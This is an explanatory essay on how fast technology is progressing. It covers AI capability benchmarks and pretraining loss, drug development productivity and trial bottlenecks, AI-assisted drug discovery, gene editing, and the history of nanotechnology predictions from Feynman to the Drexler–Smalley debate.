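Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however the researchers prepared the data. Across those three, the pair of straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved about two to three times as fast. But for any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves also did well, so the researchers could not settle on one growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because the two straight lines imply that AI will keep improving at its present pace, while the other curves imply that progress will keep speeding up.

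WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their reasoning models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that agree are not independent, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding. A burst of this training would make all three measures show faster progress, even if AI were improving no faster at other tasks.

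### One acceleration per company

The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, but that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October of that year. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that only OpenAI sped up in 2024, and that this looked like a general acceleration because OpenAI's models later set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

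Epoch AI's scores support this account. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index. Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It then rose by 12.5 points in six and a half months, or about 23 points a year. These rates are rough because each is based on only two models, but the timing of the acceleration fits the account.

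The argument matters because AI itself might have caused the second change. Some people attribute Anthropic's faster pace to AI systems that help its staff write code. If they are right, better AI could keep speeding up the development of still better AI. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which would make the speedup a one-time gain. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The estimate that most favours the coding explanation is in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that this implies individual researchers there are more than twice as productive. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace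 of progress, however, because experiments also need computing power and time.

### How well a model predicts text

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures a model at an earlier stage. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in huge amounts of text, which is known as pretraining. Reinforcement learning and other refinements come afterwards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Testers show the model a text it has not seen and note the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and change the sign:

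L = −(1/N) × (ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave the i-th token. Perplexity is exp(L). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has an L of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that METR fitted two joined straight lines to these results, leaving out an unreleased model. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

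These rates are much lower than the others for AI. A yearly fall of 0.156 in log-perplexity means that k is −0.156 for perplexity, so perplexity falls 14% a year and halves every 4.4 years. The price of transistors fell more than three times as fast. But no one knows how much useful ability a given fall in perplexity brings. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The rate is therefore nearly impossible to compare with rates outside AI, though changes in it are still informative.

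Even the timing of the acceleration differs between log-perplexity and the other measures. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period the ECI rose from 126 to 153, and it began rising faster in 2024. Log-perplexity started to fall quickly only in early 2026, and the ECI then stayed on its existing trend until at least June. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar log-perplexities, but their ECI scores are 21 points apart.

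Reinforcement learning explains much of this, because it improves models after the stage that log-perplexity measures. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Reinforcement learning does not so easily explain why the index stayed on trend despite faster pretraining in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, but this is still a hypothesis.

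Part of the break may also come from how OpenAI took its measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A longer token is harder to predict because it contains more of the text. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, newer models would look worse than they were, and the slow early decline would be partly an illusion. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a broader worry that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

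A genuine break may also have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the delayed research and used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months.

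If gw is right, the record contains a delayed jump, and an average over the whole period describes the underlying pace better than either slope. METR's two slopes imply a total fall of about 0.19 between the start of 2023 and November 2026, or roughly 0.05 a year. That is about double the early rate, while the later slope of 0.156 a year is about seven times the early rate. The explanation seems plausible for OpenAI. If it is correct, the decline should slow once the backlog is used up. A continued fall at 0.156 a year through 2027 would be strong evidence against it.

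OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits for log-perplexity and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve, which also falls over time, and listing objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica picks out two further objections from Anthropic's reply: a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and they could spend the time waiting at a limit finding better ways to train models. Those two objections concern regulation,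 but the omission of reinforcement learning is equally a problem for anyone who wants a single number for the pace of AI, as the flat years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show.

### Discoveries outside the tests

If AI has become much more capable, people who use it should be making more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in August by plotting public records of discoveries and checking whether any of the curves became steeper from about January 2026. The results differed sharply between fields.

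Disclosures of security flaws showed the clearest acceleration. Developers of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption software, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August, at least 18 of them found by AI. The count for the Firefox browser rose from 210 to 342 by early August, and Microsoft's yearly rate grew to about 2.5 times its previous level. These counts overstate the growth in important flaws, since the more serious categories generally grew less. According to the security company VulnCheck, disclosed flaws increased by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but flaws that attackers are known to have exploited increased by only 10%. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so that gap could still close.

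METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of monthly preprints in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, doubled between January and July 2026, but preprints are a poor measure of discovery. AI had also contributed to three solutions during the year to problems on five established lists of open problems, which METR called weak evidence. Much stronger evidence has come since. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen in 2000, only one of which mathematicians had solved in the previous 25 years.

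Progress in optimization, the search for faster or more efficient methods, showed no clear acceleration in any of seven records. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and was still on that trend. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019. That is a k of about 0.94, similar to the long-run estimate for algorithmic efficiency in language models. Five contributions to the contest are credited to AI, but they account for only a small share of the speedup.

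METR found this puzzling, because optimization has clear scores and AI systems had beaten several published records. Among the possible reasons it gives are that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws, that AI may be better suited to some problems than others, and that AI companies may be keeping their best optimizations secret. If they are, the public records would lack the discoveries that speed up AI itself, so the flat records are weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the companies.

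### From checkable tasks to open-ended work

Security flaws and proofs can be checked, as can the results of most benchmarks, but much paid work has no such check. In March 2026 METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. METR warned that reading such scores naively could exaggerate how useful AI agents are. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

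The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work closer to ordinary employment, using freelance projects that clients once paid for. It measures how often reviewers judge an agent's result to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

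The score rose 16-fold in 13 months, but it cannot keep growing exponentially for long, because another 16-fold rise would take it to about 680%. The result also depends greatly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in the same comparison, half as much as Fable 5.2. Still, the index is good evidence that recent gains extend well beyond mathematics and programming puzzles, since agents failed on nearly every project a year ago and Fable 5.2 now succeeds on about two in five.

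*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded them by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. The index therefore has a serious weakness as a guide to useful work.

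This trial measures ability at one date, so it can't show a rate of progress without results for older models on the same tasks. Low scores are compatible with very fast improvement. The little evidence on rates suggests that ability on open-ended tasks starts lower but also rises quickly. METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although the length of task AI could complete differed greatly between fields, and the Remote Labor Index rose steeply between its two dates. A field in which AI lags by a factor of eight in task length would be three doublings behind, or about a year at the pace since 2023. That estimate assumes the same doubling time in every field, which is least certain for work that a computer can't mark.

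## What biotechnology has delivered in medicine

Computer tests can't establish whether a new medicine works, so doctors have to give it to patients and wait, sometimes for years, to find out. Medicine is therefore a hard test of whether faster tools bring faster results, and for most of the past 75 years faster tools did not speed up results in medicine.

### Cheaper tools, costlier drugs

Between September 2001 and October 2011, the cost of reading a human-sized genome fell about 12,000-fold. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that the data held at the European Bioinformatics Institute were doubling about every 12 months, and that chemists had far larger collections of compounds to test. Despite these improvements in research tools, the cost of developing a new drug kept rising.

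Jack Scannell and three colleagues called this pattern Eroom's law ("Moore" spelt backwards) in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the number had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. That is a k of −0.077, so research spending per drug rose by about 8% a year. Over the sixty years to 2010, the number of drugs per billion dollars halved almost seven times, which is about a hundredfold fall.

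Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts the average research cost of a new drug by 2010 at $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures. A hundredfold fall in productivity since 1950 implies that a drug cost about $22 million then. The post mocks Kurzweil's idea of accelerating returns by extending the trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the whole world produces. The extrapolation is ludicrous, as the post acknowledges, but the trend has a longer record than most of the exponential trends people quote about AI.

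The cost of developing a new drug at any one date is much less certain than its long-term rise. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. One is a median of $985 million, based on public accounts for 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. The other is a mean of about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. The gap equals about 14 years of cost growth under Eroom's law, so comparing an estimate of one kind with a later estimate of the other could show almost any trend.

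Eroom's law also covers more than biotechnology in the strict sense. Of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2025, 34 were new molecular entities, mostly made by ordinary chemistry, and 12 were biologics, which come from living cells. Researchers use genomics and other biotechnology to develop both kinds, so the law is a fair test of what these tools have done for drug research, though it is a poorer measure of biotechnology's own products.

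### Why better tools did not help more

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of effective older ones. The paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since songwriters would also struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody tired of them. Regulators tighten their rules after safety scandals and seldom loosen them. Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and spending more. They also relied too heavily on brute-force testing of huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, hoping that a hit would work in a patient.

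Scannell later connected the first and last of these in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of the original, though the drug works as well as before. Such generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. This is excellent for patients, but companies can make little profit from a slightly better antibiotic or antidepressant, so they turn to diseases that past research failed to find effective treatments for, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers that have spread.

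Laboratory models also work badly for those diseases. Infected mice reliably show whether an antibiotic will cure a person, which is partly why there are so many cheap antibiotics. No mouse model of Alzheimer's disease is as good. In Scannell's account, good models fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs, leaving researchers to run ever-cheaper tests that predict less and less.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory tests N molecules and picks the one with the best score. Both the scores and the benefit to patients follow a bell curve, and r is the correlation between them. The expected benefit of the chosen molecule, in standard deviations, is

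benefit = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the best score to expect among N molecules. For 10,000 molecules m is 3.85, and for a million it is 4.86. With r at 0.5, testing 10,000 molecules gives an expected benefit of 1.93. With r at 0.4, it takes a million molecules to reach 1.94. A small loss of accuracy has cancelled a hundredfold increase in testing. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) came to the same conclusion with a fuller model, and points out that many people in drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 in the correlation as too small to care about, or impossible to know.

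Some direct evidence suggests that laboratory models can be this weak. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. A fifth led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drug therapies the review could classify by eventual outcome, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in the animals. Another 29 had approval for a different use.

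A more familiar explanation is that researchers picked the low-hanging fruit first, making the easy discoveries and leaving the harder ones. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely explain which discoveries they mean. They may also underestimate how hard the old discoveries were, and the argument is circular if the only evidence that the remaining ones are harder is that research has become less productive. Researchers have certainly not run out of chemistry to explore, since the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and many biological targets remain untried.

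Better disease models would help, but companies have only a weak incentive to pay for them. A patent protects a molecule but does little to protect the discovery that blocking a certain protein helps patients, which every competitor can use as soon as a trial demonstrates it.

### The turn after 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. According to Scannell, the FDA had approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until then, and the number has roughly doubled since. Productivity per dollar recovered only modestly, because spending rose too. Even if productivity doubled, that would reverse one of the seven halvings.

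Scannell credits genetics for part of the recovery. Cheap sequencing lets researchers find patients who share a genetic fault, and a disease with one genetic cause is much easier to model in a laboratory. This is the clearest case of cheaper biotechnology tools leading to more medicines. But many of these diseases are rare, so the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 were designated as treatments for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

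The same report has the yearly approvals of the FDA's drug centre.

| Year | Novel drugs | Year | Novel drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 | 2021 | 50 |
| 2017 | 46 | 2022 | 37 |
| 2018 | 59 | 2023 | 54 |
| 2019 | 48 | 2024 | 50 |
| 2020 | 53 | 2025 | 46 |

The first five years average 45.6 and the last five 47.4, a rise of less than 1% a year. The step up after 2010 was real, but approvals have been on a plateau for most of the decade since. (The FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, brought the 2025 total to 58.)

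FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 approvals by 9 October, as many as in the whole of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 60, just above the 2018 figure. One good year is weak evidence of a trend, since approvals fell to 48 in 2019. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, forecasts that 350 to 400 new substances will be launched worldwide in the next five years, about the same as the 388 launched in the five years to 2025.

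A count of approvals also gives every drug equal weight. The 2026 list includes both Rasonque, a pancreatic cancer drug that blocks a family of proteins chemists long thought no drug could reach, and Ambelvist, a dye that makes scans easier to read. Scannell makes the same point about the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were worth more to the world than many ordinary years of approvals. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but he doubts anyone can measure them precisely.

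### Where the years go

Developing a drug begins with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. There is no standard figure for how long it takes to find one, because academic scientists may study a protein for decades before a company becomes interested. The stages after that are better known.

The times for laboratory work below are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010, as are the success rates for that work. The times for human trials come from Joseph DiMasi and colleagues' 2016 study of those 106 products, and run from the start of one stage to the start of the next. The success rates from Phase I onwards are for 2014 to 2023, from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

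| Stage | Main question | Years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | Does it act on the target? | 4.5 | 51% |
| Tests in cells and animals | Is it safe enough to try in people? | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I trial | What dose can people tolerate? | 1.7 | 47% |
| Phase II trial | Does it seem to help patients? | 2.5 | 28% |
| Phase III trial | Does it help in a large group? | 2.6 | 55% |
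| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 | 92% |

The total is about thirteen and a half years, eight of them after the first human dose. Multiplying the last four rates gives 6.7%, so about one in 15 candidates that enter human trials is approved. Counting from the start of laboratory work, about one project in 42 succeeds.

Human trials have not been getting faster. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. That matches the 2022 peak, after falls to 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 the year before.

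Drug candidates also fail more often than they used to. Chancellor cites four successive studies in which the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I fell from 10.4% to 9.6%, 7.9% and then 6.7%. Part of this fall may be good news, because companies can now use Phase I to drop weak candidates before the expensive stages. Phase I trials used to test safety in healthy volunteers, and more than 75% of candidates passed in 2006–08. Companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs of benefit, and fewer than 40% of candidates pass. But success rates in Phases II and III also fell, which earlier screening should have prevented. More of the industry's work is also now on cancer, where only 4.7% of candidates succeed.

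Most drug programmes fail, but the exact success rate depends on how analysts count them. Chancellor's figures treat one drug tested for two diseases as two programmes. A large study quoted in *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* put the overall chance of success at 13.8% for 2000 to 2015, about twice Chancellor's rate.

### The bottleneck

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and discovery accounts for 4 of them. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years. The other 8 years stay as they were, so the total falls to 8.4 years, which is only 1.4 times as fast. In general,

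new total = T × (1 − f + f/s)

where T is the old total, f is the share of it that the faster stage used to take, and s is how many times faster that stage has become. With instant discovery, the drug would still take 8 years. A company that merely halved the time for trials and review, and left discovery alone, would also get to 8 years.

This is why a tool can improve as fast as DNA sequencing has without much effect on when patients get a drug. For the same reason, faster regulatory review can do little on its own. In 2025 the FDA began a voucher scheme that aims to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two, and the first product to go through it was a relaunched antibiotic. Saving ten months would shorten a 12-year project by about 7%.

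The example is about the wait for one drug. The number of new drugs per year could still rise if faster discovery supplied more candidates, even if each one took 8 years to test. But at current failure rates, ten times as many candidates would need ten times as many trials, and correspondingly more money and volunteers. A higher success rate avoids this problem because the same trials produce more medicines.

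### A gene editor made for one baby

The most striking case of speed is the treatment of one patient, KJ Muldoon. He had a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain or kill. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a base editor, a molecular tool that changes one letter of DNA, to correct his mutation in the liver. They gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after starting work. Kiran Musunuru and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that May that, after two doses, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine.

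Six months is much shorter than the five and a half years that laboratory work alone usually takes. But this is one case, with no comparison group and a short follow-up when the paper came out. Sampling his liver was too risky, so the doctors could not directly measure how many cells the editor had changed. The FDA allowed the treatment for one gravely ill child within about a week of the application, so the team did not have to wait for Phase II or III trials. The team also saved time by starting with an editor and a delivery method that other researchers had spent years developing.

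That last point is the basis for new rules. Most of such a treatment stays the same from patient to patient, and the main change is a short strand of RNA that guides the editor to the right place. Under ordinary rules, each version could count as a new product that needs its own trials, which would be unworkable for a mutation that only a handful of people have. To address this, the FDA drafted a "plausible mechanism" framework, on which two Penn LDI fellows formally commented in April (*Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework*, Penn LDI, 2026). Lawyers quoted in Life Science Leader's *Understanding FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework For Genetic Medicines* (2026) think the framework gives such therapies a clearer path to market but leaves questions open.

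A more specific proposal followed on 27 October 2026. It would let developers test several variants of an editor under one application for human trials (RAPS, *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*). The next step would be one licence for multiple variants (MichBio, *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*). The plan is for treatments that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). So a company might treat many people with CPS1 deficiency, each with a different mutation, without restarting the approval process for each one.

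FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) is still a draft, and it states that its recommendations are non-binding and not for implementation. The comment period closed on 27 November. If the recommendations take effect, the number of patients treated each year will show whether KJ's case was the start of a trend.

### Gene-editing medicines for larger groups

Ordinary gene-editing medicines have moved more slowly. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators approved the first medicine based on it, Casgevy, 11 years later. That is fast for a new kind of medicine but about as long as a new drug usually takes. CRISPR therefore made editing easier but did not remove the wait for trials.

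Casgevy requires doctors to take out a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back after chemotherapy. A treatment that edits cells inside the body would be easier to give. By mid-2026, one such treatment, Intellia's CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder, had succeeded in a late-stage trial, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy*. But in October 2025 Intellia had paused two Phase III trials of a different editing drug after a patient developed severe liver damage, and the patient later died.

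In fourteen years, the field has gone from a laboratory method to an approved medicine and another late-stage success. This is a trend, but there are too few medicines to calculate a useful growth rate.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. The shape determines what can bind to the protein, including drugs. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, and scientists determined about 190,000 structures in the half century to 2022.

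The public AlphaFold database opened in July 2021 with about 365,000 predicted protein structures. A year later it had more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein in the main scientific catalogue. In the terms used earlier, this was a single jump. DeepMind had run an existing program on a much longer list of proteins, and once the list was finished there was little left to add, so the equivalent growth rate, a doubling every six weeks, should not be extrapolated. The structures are also only predictions. In 2022 DeepMind rated about 35% of them as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes.

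AlphaFold is an enormous advance in biology, whichever field gets the credit, but its effect on medicines is harder to see. Scannell accepts that AI has made real progress on protein folding, but notes that computer scientists and molecular biologists have worked together for about seventy years, including all the years in which drug research became less productive. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that fits it, but not predict whether blocking that protein will help a patient. The high failure rate in Phase II suggests that this is what researchers know least about.

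### Rentosertib and other AI-discovered drugs

Rentosertib has been a fuller test of that question than most drugs developed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for animal safety tests. Paul and colleagues estimate that this work takes four and a half years, so AI may have saved three of the thirteen and a half years needed to develop a drug, or 22%.

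In a randomised Phase IIa trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out. Among patients who took 60 mg once a day, the highest single dose, the average rose by 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group, it fell by 20.3 ml (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

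This is promising, since the disease normally makes breathing worse. But the groups had only about 18 people each. They differed by 119 ml, and the two intervals imply a margin of error of about 125 ml either way, so the trial cannot rule out chance. Larger and longer trials are needed. Rentosertib does not appear on the FDA's lists of approvals for 2025 or for 2026 up to 9 October. Another drug for the same disease, Jascayd, was approved in 2025.

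*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives better evidence than one small trial of one drug on whether AI generally improves a drug's chance of success. The institute compared drug programmes at small companies that had verifiably used AI with similar programmes that had not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a much higher share than among the others. In Phase II they did no better or worse, and too few had reached Phase III to analyse.

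If AI raised the Phase I success rate in Chancellor's figures from 47% to 75% and changed nothing else, the chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Companies would then need to test nine or ten candidates per approval instead of 15. That would be a large gain, though it would only restore the rate of a decade ago. The gain is uncertain because the group of AI programmes was small and companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025. Most of the AI programmes designed molecules for already known targets, which fits with better results in Phase I, the stage that depends most on the molecule.

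### Can the limits loosen?

On one reading, human biology limits how fast medicine can advance. A trial of a drug that slows a disease has to last long enough for the untreated patients to get worse, and computers can't shorten that wait. *Need for NAMs* gathered 25 publications on drugs that entered human trials between 1963 and 2017. *Six decades of evidence*, a follow-up replying to a critic, puts the failure rate at roughly 80% to 91% throughout and attributes about 77% of reported failures to biology. If half a century of better tools barely changed that rate, AI may not change it either. Scannell expects AI to help modestly in the near term, because it needs good data and the data on unsolved diseases come from the same poor disease models that misled people before.

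The critic, Groenen, doubts that biology explains so much. Companies decide which drugs to test, in which patients and at what dose, so a drug may fail because its trial was badly planned. He also suggests that the high failure rate partly reflects an economic balance, in which companies that get better at choosing drugs respond by trying harder diseases. The failure rate could then stay the same while medicine improved, so a constant rate does not prove a lack of progress.

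People who expect a speed-up can also point out that much of the ten years is not spent on biology. Levy reports in *IQVIA 2025 report sizes up trends in new drug launches, other areas* that idle time between trials fell from 32 months per programme in 2022 to about 17 in 2024. Companies saved more than a year without any scientific advance, although idle time grew by three months in 2025. Better planning, faster recruitment and rules like those proposed for gene editors could save more time.

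Volunteers received the first doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines that December. Governments sped up the work by paying companies to overlap stages of development and to manufacture doses before they had trial results. Infections were also common enough for a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers to show within months whether the vaccine worked. No amount of money would get an answer that quickly from a trial in Alzheimer's disease.

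The two readings differ most clearly over Phase II, where trials first test whether a drug helps. If better prediction doubled the pass rate there from 28% to 56%, the chance of approval would double to 13% and each new drug would require seven or eight candidates, even if every trial took as long as before. The AI programmes in IQVIA's data have not yet passed this stage more often than comparable programmes.

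## Nanotechnology: what was predicted and what has been built

Nanotechnology has no measure of progress comparable to the price of a genome or the yearly count of new drugs, so the best available test is to compare predictions with what laboratories and factories have built since. Molecular manufacturing has missed the dates its advocates set for it. Nanotechnology in the broad, official sense has done much better, and it can look like one of the fastest fields if computer chips are counted.

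### From Feynman to Drexler

The physicist Richard Feynman described the idea to the American Physical Society in December 1959, in a talk titled *Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1959). He calculated that the information in all the world's books, about 24 million volumes, would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide if each bit took up 100 atoms. He also suggested a way to make tiny machines in stages. An operator would control mechanical hands a quarter of the normal size, and each set would build ten more sets at a quarter of its own size. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would need less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe.

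Feynman then imagined arranging atoms one by one in any chemically stable pattern. He knew of no physical law against it, but gave no date beyond "the great future". He also remarked in passing that he knew of no field progressing faster than biology.

The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining with tolerances of a micrometre or less, according to MIT Technology Review. Eric Drexler later gave the word a chemical meaning. In 1981 he proposed that engineers design proteins as a first step towards machines that position reactive molecules. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the "assembler", which would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", and his *Nanosystems* (1992) set out the physics and engineering in detail. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that by 2004 Drexler's work emphasised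 desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves.

### How a machine would place molecules

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid or gas until they collide, and chemists rely on some sites being more reactive than others. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would instead bring the molecules together at a chosen place:

1. The machine holds a tool, a molecule with a reactive fragment at its tip.
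2. It moves the tip to the chosen site and pushes until a bond forms.
3. It pulls the tool back. The fragment stays behind if its bond to the tool breaks before its new bond does.
4. It fits a fresh fragment and moves to the next site.

In Drexler's example for carbon, the tool inserts a fragment into a strained part of the product, turns 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding the fragment, and then pulls to break the other. He described the larger system in letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Conveyors would carry the molecules, computers would control the tools, and larger devices would join small parts into bigger ones.

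Drexler expected such tools to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as computer circuits switch. He argued that their output would be high because a moving part a millionth of the size can repeat its motion a million times as often, which raises a factory's output per kilogram of machinery a millionfold.

### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He was as hopeful about nanotechnology as Drexler but did not believe in assemblers. He raised his main objections in a 1997 interview in Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* and again in *Scientific American* in 2001. Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and three more letters followed.

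Smalley argued that adding one atom to a structure also affects 10 or 20 atoms around it. Each can move in three directions, so a machine would have to control as many as 60 movements at once. He said the machine could not fit enough fingers into the space, because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and he called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would stick to the fingers and the machine could not release them.

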